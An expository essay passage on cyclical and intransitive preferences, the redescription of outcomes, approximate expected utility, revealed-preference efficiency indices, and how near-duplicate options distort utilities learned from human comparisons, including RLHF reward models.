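Gamble X pays more than gamble Y with probability 2/3, Y pays more than gamble Z with probability 2/3, and Z pays more than X with probability 5/9. A person who always chooses the gamble that is more likely to pay more therefore has cyclical preferences. Twenty-two people answered every question 60 times over 30 sessions, and seven showed significant evidence of cyclical preferences at least some of the time. This is good evidence that some people have cyclical preferences, but X, Y and Z are not nearly identical, and the cycle does not depend on anyone ignoring small differences.

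Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used the time people took to choose to test whether cycles are due to random error. People usually decide slowly when they are close to indifferent, which is also when errors are most likely, so cycles caused by error should contain slow choices. In a simple first analysis of two earlier lottery experiments, the researchers counted a choice as fast if it took less than the participant's median time. Fast choices alone made up 54 per cent of the cycles in one experiment and 90 per cent in the other. Using a stricter method that requires no assumption about the form of the errors, they also found cycles that no combination of transitive preferences and noise could explain.

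In *Commentary: "Neural signatures of intransitive preferences"*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) had already disputed the experiment with the higher figure, objecting that the original researchers identified intransitive participants with an index not based on any model of choice. The analysis of response times does not use that index, so the objection does not directly affect it. But a fast choice may not express a considered preference. Someone who takes the larger prize whenever two chances of winning look similar will answer quickly and consistently, but might give up the rule after seeing that it makes their preferences intransitive.

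The most common cycles in these data resemble the self-torturer's. People repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, and then accepted a much larger prize for a much worse chance, which took them back to where they started. No utility function can represent those choices if they express preferences. Tversky doubted that such behaviour is necessarily irrational, because ignoring small differences saves effort and usually leads to nearly the same choice as weighing everything. He added that people who rely on such shortcuts assume the world isn't designed to take advantage of them. The trader with the dial does design his offers to take advantage of them, and perhaps so does the car dealer who offers accessories one at a time.

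## Maurice's holiday and the question of what counts as a different outcome

The self-torturer can break his cycle of preferences only by giving up one of them. Other people whose preferences seem cyclical can defend them by denying that the outcome at the end of the cycle is the one they started from.

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome imagines a man called Maurice, who chooses between holidays two at a time. Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. He prefers staying at home to Rome, because cities bore him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go to the mountains. Choosing Rome over the mountains seems to him cultured rather than cowardly. These preferences form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them. Yet Maurice has a sensible reason for each preference,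 and Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, finds it hard to call him irrational. The cycle arises because cowardice matters in only one of the three comparisons, not because Maurice ignores small differences.

### Turning one outcome into two

Maurice can reply that "staying at home" is really two outcomes. If he has refused Rome, it is a quiet week. If he has refused the mountains, it is a quiet week and an act of cowardice. His ranking, from best to worst, is then

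home (Rome refused), Rome, mountaineering, home (mountains refused).

The cycle has gone, and utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1 represent his preferences. Philosophers call this kind of redescription reindividuation.

Maurice's two possible weeks at home are nearly identical. He sits in the same chair and reads the same books in both, and they differ only in which holiday he turned down. Yet one is his best outcome and the other is his worst.

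His explanation also commits him to choosing Rome when all three holidays are on offer, if it is still cowardly to refuse the mountains and stay home. In that case, the only week at home he can have is the bad one.

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, recounts a similar example by the economist Amartya Sen. A friend lets a guest choose between two desserts and eats the other. The guest takes a big apple rather than an orange, and an orange rather than a small apple. But he politely takes a small apple rather than a big one. Splitting "big apple" into two outcomes is easy to defend, because the friend gets an orange in one case and a small apple in the other. Maurice's split is more controversial, because nothing differs except what he refused and what that shows about him.

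### Why unlimited splitting proves too much

Filipović's example of an investor called Herb shows the danger. Herb wants only the highest return, but he prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He just hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could have Volkswagen. If Maurice may treat his week at home as two different outcomes, Herb can do the same with Fiat, separating "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" from "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen". He can then put the first at the top of his ranking and the second at the bottom, which makes his preferences transitive too.

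The same method works for any preferences. Suppose there are five options, which form ten pairs. Most patterns of choice among these options contain a cycle. We replace each option with four outcomes, one for each alternative it could face, for a total of 20. "A when the alternative is B" can only compete with "B when the alternative is A", so each outcome appears in exactly one possible choice. A cycle needs choices that share outcomes, so none can occur, and we can always assign 1 to whatever a person chooses and 0 to whatever she refuses. A money pump couldn't expose anyone either, because the outcome she ended up with would never count as the one she started with.

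Tversky warned in 1975 that without constraints on how we interpret outcomes, the theory becomes empty, both as a description of choice and as a standard for it. Broome directed this objection at followers of David Hume. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) defines a Humean as someone who believes that no preference is irrational on its own, not even preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's little finger. A moderate Humean, unlike an extreme one, adds that some preferences are irrational in combination, such as those that violate transitivity. But if anyone can escape a violation by splitting one outcome into two, the moderate position permits every pattern of choice, just as the extreme one does. Broome argued that we can prevent this only by saying that some preferences are irrational on their own, which no Humean can accept.

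Some people argue that a sufficiently capable AI will avoid incoherent preferences, so it will act as if it maximised expected utility and will therefore pursue goals, perhaps dangerous ones. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, makes a related objection: if outcomes are whole histories of the universe, any behaviour maximises some utility function. We can give a system one point whenever it does what it would in fact do after the history so far, and no points otherwise. A robot that only twitches then gets the highest possible score, although it has no goal in the ordinary sense. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* accepts the argument as technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that coherence still pushes a system towards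 consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Another reply is that developers train AI systems by grading their results, which would eliminate a system that ran in circles. That is plausible, but it relies on a fact about training as well as on the axioms, so it is compatible with Shah's point.

### Which differences justify a split

Broome's solution is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. He also states the idea as a rational requirement of indifference, which says that a rational person must be indifferent between two outcomes if no justifier separates them. Herb's two Fiat outcomes are a single outcome on the first version and two outcomes that he must rank equally on the second. Either way, a utility function gives them the same number, and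 Herb's preferences form a cycle again.

Maurice fares better, at least if he is right that refusing the mountains is cowardly. For Broome, a justifier is something that affects how good an outcome is, and real cowardice would make the week at home worse. Mamou takes the principle to imply that a week at home is the same outcome whether or not Maurice has refused the mountains, but that follows only if refusing them is not cowardly or if cowardice does not matter.

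It is often unclear what counts as a justifier. In Filipović's variation on the example, Maurice expects to spend his week at home watching a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. Whether this feeling justifies a preference depends on whether it makes the week worse in a way that a rational person may care about, which is close to the question we were using the principle to settle. If unpleasant feelings are enough, Herb's hatred of Fiat seems to qualify as well.

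A Humean can reply that a difference needs no justification as long as the person actually cares about it. In *Rational preference*, James Dreier, who finds Humeanism strongly attractive, proposes asking Maurice whether he cares that staying at home would mean refusing the mountains in particular. If he does, his preferences are rational. If he never noticed the cycle, or noticed it but didn't care about the difference, they are irrational, even though somebody else could invent a description that made them transitive. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, think Dreier is right to object to such invented reasons. For example, a guest's politeness cannot explain his choice of apple if it played no part in that choice.

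Dreier's test partly relies on choices that Maurice can never face. The four outcomes in Maurice's ranking form six pairs, but he can choose only between home (Rome refused) and Rome, between Rome and mountaineering, and between mountaineering and home (mountains refused). He can only imagine choosing between home (Rome refused) and mountaineering, because if he could go mountaineering, staying at home would mean refusing the mountains. For Dreier, a preference for home (Rome refused) here would help to show that Maurice's ranking is genuine.

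Mamou objects with the example of Mauricette, who has the same cycle of preferences as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city, but she prefers home to Rome because she would be homesick in Italy if she knew she could have stayed at home. Her attitude to home does not depend on what she refused, so she may fail a test designed for Maurice. The problem seems to be the wording of the test rather than the idea behind it. We should split Rome instead, which gives the ranking Rome (mountains refused), mountaineering, home, Rome (home refused), and ask her about those outcomes. Mamou anticipates such a revision but thinks it would require people to consider too many imaginary comparisons.

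The philosopher Philip Pettit suggested distinguishing outcomes by the properties that a person desires or wants to avoid. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that this differs much in practice from going by her preferences, since the properties she cares about are her reasons for having those preferences. All of these Humean criteria are limited in that we can't tell from Herb's choices alone whether he violates transitivity, so we have to ask him about his attitudes. He satisfies transitivity if he sincerely hates owning Fiat shares when he could have had Volkswagen, but violates it if he doesn't care, so the condition still excludes something.

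Mamou defends the moderate Humean differently, arguing that decision theory assumes the description of a problem already contains everything the person cares about. Maurice may list three outcomes or four, but he cannot claim that both lists are complete. His preferences are irrational if the list of three is complete, but not if the list of four is. Decision theory does not determine which list is right, so too much splitting is not a fault in the theory. This protects it from Broome's objection by leaving the difficult part to a theory of how to represent decisions, which Mamou says has yet to be developed. Until then, Herb can pick his list after he has seen which one makes his preferences consistent.

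Filipović concludes that no restriction on splitting works, because each is either too permissive or unjustified. He suggests giving up the finer descriptions and accepting that transitivity is required in only some areas of life. It could then apply to Herb, who is only trying to make money, but not to Maurice. Maurice would then no longer have a utility function.

### Ribbons, socks and a cent

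Broome's principle can change the answer for the collector of gold. If a ribbon cannot justify a preference, each plain piece and its ribboned twin are the same outcome, and weight in kilograms works as a utility function. Likewise, if the colour of socks cannot justify a preference, the sock owner's preferences no longer conflict with expected utility. A Humean would say that the collector's liking for ribbons is enough to make the plain and ribboned pieces different outcomes.

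The principle removes the obstacle to a utility function only where the second consideration is trivial in kind. Suppose the collector cares first about gold and, when the weights are equal, about whether a stranger's headache stops. Relief from a headache can clearly justify a preference, so Broome would treat the twins as different outcomes, and the collector's ranking again has no utility function. One could still object to her priorities, but not by claiming that she has counted one outcome twice.

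The principle also doesn't exclude preferences because they are slight. An extra cent makes an outcome slightly better, so it justifies a slight preference. Herb's preference could be very strong and still lack a justifier. If we think some preferences are too slight to count, we need a rule about how strong a preference must be.

A rule that counts two outcomes as the same whenever they differ by less than some small amount would merge all 401 cups of coffee into a single outcome, because sameness is transitive.

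### Three policies for very close outcomes

Baccelli and Mongin remark that defenders of redescription seem to have considered only finer descriptions. To see what coarser ones would do, suppose we know the utility of every outcome, on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. We can treat outcomes that are very close together in at least three ways.

- Keep every distinction, so that any difference in utility makes one outcome better.
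- Use a threshold of 0.01, and treat two outcomes as equal unless their utilities differ by more than that.
- Round every utility down to two decimal places, and treat outcomes as equal if their rounded utilities are the same.

The policies give different results for these pairs:

| Utilities | Difference | Every distinction | Threshold | Rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4999 and 0.5001 | 0.0002 | different | equal | different |
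| 0.5001 and 0.5099 | 0.0098 | different | equal | equal |
| 0.5099 and 0.5150 | 0.0051 | different | equal | different |
| 0.5001 and 0.5150 | 0.0149 | different | different | different |

Under the threshold, 0.5001 counts as equal to 0.5099, and 0.5099 counts as equal to 0.5150, but 0.5001 does not count as equal to 0.5150. This is the coffee drinker's intransitive indifference. Rounding avoids it because every outcome belongs to exactly one bin, so two outcomes that share a bin with a third also share it with each other. The rounded utilities therefore always give a weak order.

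But rounding puts the boundaries in arbitrary places. It separates 0.4999 from 0.5001 and merges 0.5001 with 0.5099, although the second difference is 49 times as large as the first. If we round to the nearest hundredth instead, the boundaries move to 0.495, 0.505 and so on, which merges the first pair and separates the second, even though the outcomes themselves have not changed. If we placed the boundaries at random, still 0.01 apart, they would separate the first pair 2 per cent of the time and the second pair 98 per cent of the time. Rounding therefore reflects the sizes of differences on average, but any particular set of boundaries can separate a close pair and merge a more distant one.

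Although rounding is meant to ignore slight preferences, it can also exaggerate them. Suppose someone has the outcome worth 0.4999 and can exchange it for a gamble between the outcome worth 0.5001 and the worst outcome, worth 0. Given the exact utilities, she should accept only if the risk of the worst outcome is below about one in 2,500. Rounding down turns the two utilities into 0.49 and 0.50, which makes the difference between them 50 times as large, and she would then accept any risk below one in 50.

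Over a long series of choices, however, rounding is much safer than a threshold. In the numerical model of the self-torturer, setting 150 is best, and no later step makes him worse off by more than 0.0081. With a threshold of 0.01, none of those steps counts as a loss, so if he moves up whenever the next setting is not worse, he goes all the way to 1,000. If he rounds the utility of each setting instead, settings 140 to 160 tie for best at 1.27, and setting 161 rounds to 1.26. He stops at 160, having lost less than 0.003. The stopping point depends on where the rounding boundaries fall, and if we shift them by 0.005, he stops at 167. But rounding cannot hide a large total loss, because it applies to the utility of each setting and not to the difference between one setting and the next.

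The simplest option is to keep every distinction. The self-torturer then stops at 150, and no boundaries are needed. The main objection is that nobody knows utilities to four decimal places. If our estimates can be wrong by 0.005, we have little reason to believe that the outcome at 0.5001 is better than the one at 0.4999. But this is a reason to be unsure which outcome is better, not to treat them as equal. Acting on the estimates does little harm anyway, since even if each is wrong by the full 0.005, choosing the worse outcome loses less than 0.01 in utility. Expected utility already gives slight preferences very little weight, so their slightness is no reason to remove them. Preferences like Herb's are doubtful because of their basis, not their size, so no choice of threshold or bins will fix them.

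## The Allais choices and axioms violated by a small amount

Rounding changes the outcomes and leaves the axioms alone. We can also keep the outcomes and let the axioms fail by a small amount. Chambers and Echenique (2026), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, study what then happens to utility functions. They begin with four lotteries based on examples that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953:

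- A: an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, otherwise nothing
- B: $3,000 for certain
- C: a 20 per cent chance of $4,000, otherwise nothing
- D: a 25 per cent chance of $3,000, otherwise nothing

Many people prefer B to A but C to D. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered these choices in a 1979 experiment, with the prizes in Israeli pounds, and 80 per cent of participants chose B while 65 per cent chose C. (Chambers and Echenique give majorities of 82 and 83 per cent, but those belong to a similar pair of choices in the same study.)

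### The independence axiom

Expected utility theory cannot represent someone who prefers B to A and C to D. Let winning nothing have utility 0 and winning $4,000 have utility 1. Lottery A then has an expected utility of 0.8, so anyone who prefers B to A must give $3,000 a utility above 0.8. C has an expected utility of 0.2, and D has an expected utility of a quarter of the utility of $3,000, so anyone who prefers C to D must give $3,000 a utility below 0.8.

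The pattern violates independence. In symbols, the axiom requires that if p is at least as good as q, then for any third option r and any probability λ,

λp + (1 − λ)r is at least as good as λq + (1 − λ)r.

Here p is B, q is A, r is winning nothing and λ is 1/4. A one-in-four chance of A is a 20 per cent chance of $4,000, which is C, and a one-in-four chance of B is D. Someone who prefers B to A should therefore prefer D to C.

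The usual argument for the axiom divides the lottery into two stages. Suppose a player draws one ball from a bag of four. Three of the balls end the game with nothing. If she draws the fourth, she chooses between A and B, and she would choose B. Now suppose she has to choose before the draw. Her choice matters only if she draws the fourth ball, and then she will be in the same position as before, where she prefers B. If she commits to A in advance, she will want to change her plan as soon as it matters.

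She might reply that ending up with nothing is worse when she could have had $3,000 for certain. Like Maurice, she would be splitting one outcome into two. If regret lowers the utility of nothing to −0.2 in lottery A, and $3,000 has a utility of 0.78, then A has an expected utility of 0.76 and B 0.78, while C has 0.2 and D 0.195. Both of her choices then maximise expected utility. This defence works only for someone who would feel the regret, or at least has reason to care about it.

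### Moving one probability

Chambers and Echenique instead accept the violation and ask how large it is. They use cumulative prospect theory, a model in which people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. A chance p of winning x dollars, and otherwise nothing, has the value g(p) × x^0.54, where

g(p) = p^0.74 / (p^0.74 + (1 − p)^0.74)^(1/0.74).

This makes g(0.2) about 0.25 and g(0.8) about 0.70. If we scale the values so that B, $3,000 for certain, is worth 1, then A is worth 0.82, C is worth 0.293 and D is worth 0.291. The model ranks B well above A, and C very slightly above D.

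If we raise the chance of $3,000 in lottery D from 0.25 to 0.27, D's value rises to 0.306, which is higher than C's, and the conflict between these choices disappears. Raising the chance to about 0.253 would be enough. Chambers and Echenique note that this change removes the conflict only for these four lotteries and does not show how far the model departs from expected utility elsewhere.

### How close the nearest expected utility is

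To measure a violation in general, they use the same scale as we did for the traveller. Let u(p) be the chance of the best prize, with the worst prize otherwise, that a person finds exactly as good as lottery p. If she satisfied the expected utility axioms, the value of a mixture would be the average of the values of its parts. The relaxed axiom, approximate reduction of compound lotteries, allows an error of less than e:

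|u(λp + (1 − λ)q) − (λu(p) + (1 − λ)u(q))| < e.

An experimenter can estimate e by asking people which options they find equally good. Suppose someone finds $3,000 exactly as good as an 85 per cent chance of $4,000, and D exactly as good as a 19.5 per cent chance of $4,000. She has the Allais preferences, because 0.85 is more than 0.8 and 0.195 is less than 0.2. Under exact reduction, D would be as good as a 21.25 per cent chance of $4,000, since 0.2125 is a quarter of 0.85. Her answer differs from this by 0.0175, so her answers are compatible with an e of 0.02. By the same test, the prospect theory formula is off by about 0.036, so its e is larger than the change of 0.02 that repaired the four lotteries.

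The first theorem concerns people with a complete, transitive and continuous ranking of lotteries. It also assumes that no lottery is better than the best sure prize or worse than the worst, and that a higher chance of the best prize instead of the worst is always an improvement. If such a person satisfies reduction up to e, there is an expected utility function v such that

|u(p) − v(p)| < (n − 1)e

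for every lottery p with n possible prizes, where n is at least 2. For sure prizes, u and v are equal.

In the proof, v is the average of the prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. We can build any lottery by starting with one of its prizes and mixing in the others one at a time. A lottery with n prizes needs n − 1 mixings, each of which adds an error of less than e.

The second theorem relaxes independence instead. Suppose someone is indifferent between p and q, and we mix p with r, giving p the probability λ. Exact independence says that the same mixture of q and r is equally good. The relaxed version says only that some mixture of q and r is equally good, with a probability for q that differs from λ by less than e. For a continuous weak order with N prizes in total, this guarantees an expected utility function with

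|u(p) − v(p)| < N²e.

With e = 0.02, the guarantees for a lottery that can yield any of the available prizes are as follows:

| Number of prizes | Approximate reduction | Approximate independence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 0.14 | 1.28 |

Utilities run from 0 to 1, so the second bound is uninformative when there are eight or more prizes. The true distance may be much smaller than either bound, but an experimenter who knows only that independence holds to within 0.02 cannot conclude that it is.

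Conversely, if an expected utility function with the properties in the first theorem stays within e of a person's own utility, she satisfies reduction up to 4e. Chambers and Echenique leave open whether the theorem about independence has a similar converse. They take the phrase "almost implies near" from Anderson's *"Almost" implies "near"* (1986), which shows that, for properties expressible in a certain formal language, an object that almost satisfies a property is near one that satisfies it exactly.

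### Preferences that the nearby utility loses

The person who values D at 0.195 has a nearby expected utility function that gives A 0.8, B 0.85, C 0.2 and D 0.2125. It preserves her preference for B over A but reverses her preference for C over D. No expected utility function can represent both preferences, and this one reverses the slighter, which has a margin of 0.005, compared with 0.05 for the other.

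If each lottery's utility changes by less than some bound, the ranking of two lotteries can reverse only if their utilities differed by less than twice that bound. With four prizes and e = 0.02, approximate reduction guarantees that every preference with a utility difference of at least 0.12 is preserved. Approximate independence guarantees this only for differences of at least 0.64, almost two thirds of the difference between the worst prize and the best. A coherent utility function can therefore be close to a person's own and still reverse many of her slight preferences.

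The expected utility function can reverse slight preferences only when gambles are involved. Guaranteed prizes keep their exact utilities, so if someone prefers $3,000.01 to $3,000, the function assigns $3,000.01 the higher utility, however slight the preference.

She loses little by her own standards if she follows the nearby function. If she always picks the lottery that it ranks highest, she gives up less than twice the bound in her own utility, and only 0.005 in the choice between C and D. As with rounding, the losses cannot add up over a long series of exchanges. If she never moves to a lottery that the function ranks lower, her total loss stays within twice the bound.

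This is a good reason for economists to use expected utility as an approximation, but a weaker reason for her to change her mind. If she regards choosing C as a slip, she can use the nearby function to correct it. But if she thinks certainty has value of its own, the function contradicts her preference, and a margin of only 0.005 does not show that she was wrong.

Some of these reversals may be due to noise. Chambers and Echenique cite work by McGranaghan and colleagues (2024), who argue that a fairly small perturbation of expected utility can account for many of the best-known violations. Noise affects slight preferences most, and mixing makes preferences slighter. If $3,000 has a utility of 0.85, B is better than A by 0.05, but D is better than C by only 0.0125. Bradley–Terry noise does not seem sufficient here, though, because it pulls the second choice towards an even split but cannot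 produce a majority for C. If everyone had these utilities and just enough noise for 80 per cent to choose B, about 59 per cent would still choose D.

### When the violation grows with the stakes

An axiom that looks almost satisfied in small bets may be violated by a large amount in bigger ones. Suppose someone bets on whether a ball is red and knows only that the chance is between 40 and 60 per cent. She follows the maxmin rule, which values each bet at its lowest expected payoff across the probabilities she considers possible. A bet that pays $100 if the ball is red is worth $40 to her, as is a bet that pays $100 if it is not red. An even mixture of the two pays $50 whatever the colour, so she values it at $50. Under independence, it would be worth $40 to her, so the violation is $10. If the bets pay $10,000 instead, the violation is $1,000.

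Her preferences are homothetic, which means that multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number never changes her ranking. Any violation therefore grows in proportion to the stakes and eventually exceeds every fixed limit. Chambers and Echenique prove that anyone whose preferences are homothetic, continuous and favour more money, and whose violations stay within a fixed limit, satisfies expected utility exactly. Without homotheticity, they prove that expected utility holds approximately. If her caution faded as the stakes rose, so that no violation exceeded $10, some expected utility function would give every bet a value within $20 of hers.

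The guarantee is tighter for a related problem in group decisions. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if a decision-maker and the members of her group follow expected utility, and she never ranks x below y when every member finds x at least as good, then her utility is a weighted sum of theirs, plus a constant. In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2025) lets her utility for x fall below her utility for y by at most e in such cases. He shows that some such weighted sum is then within e/2 of her utility for every option, no matter how many members the group has. The weighted sum can therefore reverse a strict preference of hers only if the difference in her utilities is less than e. He argues that some leeway is reasonable because a decision-maker rarely knows the members' preferences exactly.

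### Measuring inconsistency in purchases

Shopping records contain no lotteries or stated indifferences, so economists need another way to measure how far shoppers' choices are from rational. Suppose that one week apples cost $2 and pears $1, and a shopper spends $20 on seven apples and six pears. The next week the prices are swapped, and she spends $20 on six apples and seven pears. Each week, the other basket would have cost $19, leaving her a dollar for more fruit. If she always prefers more fruit, each purchase implies that she prefers the basket she bought to the other one, so no utility function that increases with the amount of fruit fits both purchases.

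The economist Sydney Afriat proposed a measure of such violations in 1973. We require only that each purchase be at least as good as everything that would have cost no more than a fraction k of the amount spent. Afriat's efficiency index, also called the critical cost-efficiency index, is the upper limit of the values of k for which some increasing utility function meets this requirement. For our shopper it is 0.95, because at any lower k the $19 basket no longer counts as an alternative to the $20 one and the conflict disappears.

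Economists often interpret an index of 0.95 as a waste of 5 per cent of the budget. *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021) disputes this reading and shows that the index can rate one person as more rational than another whose preferences are more stable. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) defends a cost interpretation. One utility function that fits the shopper's purchases at k = 0.95 treats the two baskets as equally good, so each week she spent $20 when she could have bought an equally good basket for $19. This explains what the index means for a single shopper, but it does not answer the objection to using it to compare people.

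Dziewulski, in *Just-noticeable difference as a behavioural foundation of the critical cost-efficiency index*, proves that the index is equivalent to a just-noticeable difference, a threshold like the coffee drinker's. An index of k means that the purchases fit a person who has a utility function and always notices when every quantity in a basket grows by more than a factor of 1/k, but may overlook smaller increases. For our shopper, 1/0.95 is about 1.053, so we can explain her purchases by supposing that she may miss an improvement of up to about 5.3 per cent. On this interpretation, she can have a utility function even though her choices follow it imperfectly when two baskets are almost equally good.

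The explanation becomes less believable as the index falls. At an index of 0.5, we would have to assume that a shopper might not notice if someone doubled everything in her basket.

Dziewulski (2021), in *A comprehensive revealed preference approach to approximate utility maximisation*, extends the result to any particular increasing utility function, so economists can also use the index to measure departures from expected utility. He also shows how to recover part of the ranking behind a person's imperfect choices. But ordinary consumer data do not show whether a shopper who failed to choose the better basket could not perceive the small difference, or saw it and did not think it worth the trouble of switching.

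## Near-copies added to the options a machine learns from

Developers who train machines on people's preferences have to estimate a utility function from whichever outcomes people happened to compare. Adding near-copies of one outcome to the comparisons can change the estimates for the other outcomes.

In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed a simple way to turn rankings into utilities. He wanted to build a person's whole utility function from many partial preferences, such as "the more people smile, the better the world is". A partial preference sorts possible worlds into chains, from worse to better. In a chain of n + 1 worlds, numbered from 0 for the worst to n for the best, world k gets the utility 2k − n. The utilities of neighbouring worlds therefore always differ by 2, and the utilities in each chain are centred on zero. Armstrong has since marked this version obsolete,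 but it clearly shows how near-copies can affect utilities.

Suppose someone prefers C to B and B to A. The utilities of A, B and C are −2, 0 and 2. If B is replaced with ten near-copies, B1 to B10, each slightly better than the last, the chain has 12 worlds and the scale runs from −11 to 11. B1 gets −9 and B10 gets 9, so the copies span 18 of the 22 units. A and B1 are 2 units apart, the same distance as between neighbouring copies.

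These numbers make little sense as strengths of preference. On the first scale, B is as good as a 50% chance of C and a 50% chance of A. On the second, B1 is as good as a 1 in 11 chance of C, and B10 is as good as a 10 in 11 chance, with A otherwise in both cases, although B1 and B10 are almost identical. Equal steps are harmless in Osborne and Rubinstein's ordinal method, which uses only the order of the utilities, but Armstrong planned to add up the utilities from different preferences, so their sizes matter.

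A reader of the proposal pointed out that copies can reverse the order of two worlds in different chains. The best world in a chain of four gets a utility of 3, and the best in a chain of three gets 2. If we add two copies of the worst world to the shorter chain, each differing from it by the position of a single atom, that chain has five worlds and its best world gets 4. Armstrong replied that all comparisons within one partial preference are meant to have the same weight, so an extremely slight preference about an atom should form a separate partial preference with a very low weight.

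### Stated weights

His later versions address this. In *Toy model piece #4*, he defines a partial preference by the change that makes one world better or worse than another, such as removing one person from it. Moving an atom is a different change, so it would normally belong to a different preference. He also rescales each chain separately, but that would not help on its own, because the ten copies would still fill nine elevenths of the new scale.

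The weights appear in *Full toy model for preference learning*, where an imaginary robot sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. We ask the robot in several phrasings how strongly it prefers one place for a cube to another, and record the average answer and how much the answers vary. We then choose utilities whose differences match the stated weights as closely as possible, measured by squared error.

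Suppose someone gives the preference for B1 over A a weight of 1, the preference for C over B10 a weight of 1, and the preference for each copy over the one before a weight of 0.001. With A at 0, B1 gets 1, B10 gets 1.009 and C gets 2.009. The copies now take up less than half a per cent of the scale. A thousand copies would take up about a third of it, which is right if each is better than the last by a thousandth.

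Copies can still distort the result when a person's answers conflict. Suppose she gives a weight of 1 to B over A, to C over B, and also to C over A. The first two answers together imply a gap of 2 between A and C, but the third implies a gap of 1. The best compromise is a gap of 4/3. If she gives the same answers about ten copies of B, whose tiny differences we can ignore, twenty answers support a gap of 2 and one supports a gap of 1. The compromise rises to 11/6, although she has told us nothing new about A and C.

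Armstrong proposes grouping similar comparisons before fitting the utilities. The robot has very slight preferences between different spots on the floor, and he suggests that machine learning could establish that the spots are much alike and ignore these preferences. He acknowledges that he is assuming the algorithm will recognise which differences are unimportant. Another option is to subtract from each weight the amount by which the robot's answers vary. A slight preference would then survive if the robot stated it consistently and disappear if its answers were erratic. This seems better than ignoring every weight below some limit, because it targets unreliable preferences rather than small ones.

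### How a reward model ranks answers

Chatbot developers usually work from people's choices rather than stated weights. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to a prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers fit a reward model to these choices and train the chatbot to give answers that the model scores highly. They usually use a Bradley–Terry model with regularisation, a small penalty on large scores that keeps them finite and ensures a single best fit.

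Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell's *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) studies what happens when choices depend on something missing from the data, such as differences between the people choosing. A model trained on these choices ranks options by their average win rate, which is the proportion of people who choose an option over another, averaged over the alternatives. This gives the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks another candidate lower.

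Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, derive the ranking from an equation that every option satisfies at the best fit:

actual average win rate = predicted average win rate + c × score,

where c is a positive number that depends on the penalty. Both terms on the right increase with the score. If one option has a higher actual win rate than another, it must therefore have a higher score. The argument assumes that the data cover every pair equally well and that the model can give each option any score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation without the penalty to Ernst Zermelo's work on tournaments in 1929.

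### A unanimous preference for one copy

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 60 per cent of people prefer answer A to answer B. We then add B′, a near-copy of B that everyone ranks just below it. The 60 per cent who prefer A to B also prefer A to B′, and the other 40 per cent prefer both B and B′ to A.

| Answer | Win rate before B′ | With B′, if everyone chooses B over B′ | With B′, if people choose between B and B′ at random |
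|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| B′ | – | 0.20 | 0.45 |

In the middle column, B wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with B′, for an average of 0.70. The copy has put B ahead of A, although 60 per cent of people still prefer A. If people choose between the copies at random, B's average is only 0.45 and A stays ahead. (Procaccia and colleagues also compare each option with itself and count that as half a win. This changes 0.60 and 0.70 to 0.57 and 0.63, but not their order.)

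Before we add B′, an unpenalised Bradley–Terry model scores A about 0.41 above B. After we add it, the model scores B about 0.31 above A and predicts that 58 per cent of people would choose B over A, though only 40 per cent do. A preference for B over B′ as slight as the one for $10.01 over $10 can have this effect if people choose consistently.

The Borda count shows that this is the problem of equal spacing again. Someone who ranks A first, B second and B′ third gives them 2, 1 and 0 points, so A beats B by one point. Someone who ranks B first, B′ second and A third gives B two points more than A. With B′ added, B's supporters seem to care twice as much about the choice between A and B as A's supporters do.

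If someone ranks many different answers between A and B, that is some evidence that she sees a large difference between A and B. But a near-copy of B is poor evidence of how far B is from A.

The reversal occurs only if more than 80 per cent of people choose B over B′. With more copies, B can overtake a much more popular answer. If 90 per cent of people preferred A to B, adding nine copies that everyone ranked just below B would put B first, with an average win rate of 0.91. Someone could add the copies deliberately to promote B.

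Training the chatbot can magnify the change. In an idealised version described by Halpern and colleagues, training multiplies the chatbot's original probability of giving each answer by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Here r is the answer's score, and β reflects how strongly the developers favour high scores. Suppose β is 10 and the chatbot was originally equally likely to give A or B. Training makes it about 58 times as likely to give A as B if the scores come from before the copy was added, but about 21 times as likely to give B as A if they come from afterwards.

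Even without copies, a group's choices do not show how strong its preferences are. If two thirds of the choices favour one answer, everyone may slightly prefer it, or half the people may prefer it very strongly while the other half slightly prefer the alternative. Procaccia and colleagues use two such populations to prove that no method can recover people's average utilities in every case, however many choices it learns from.

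### Robustness to approximate clones

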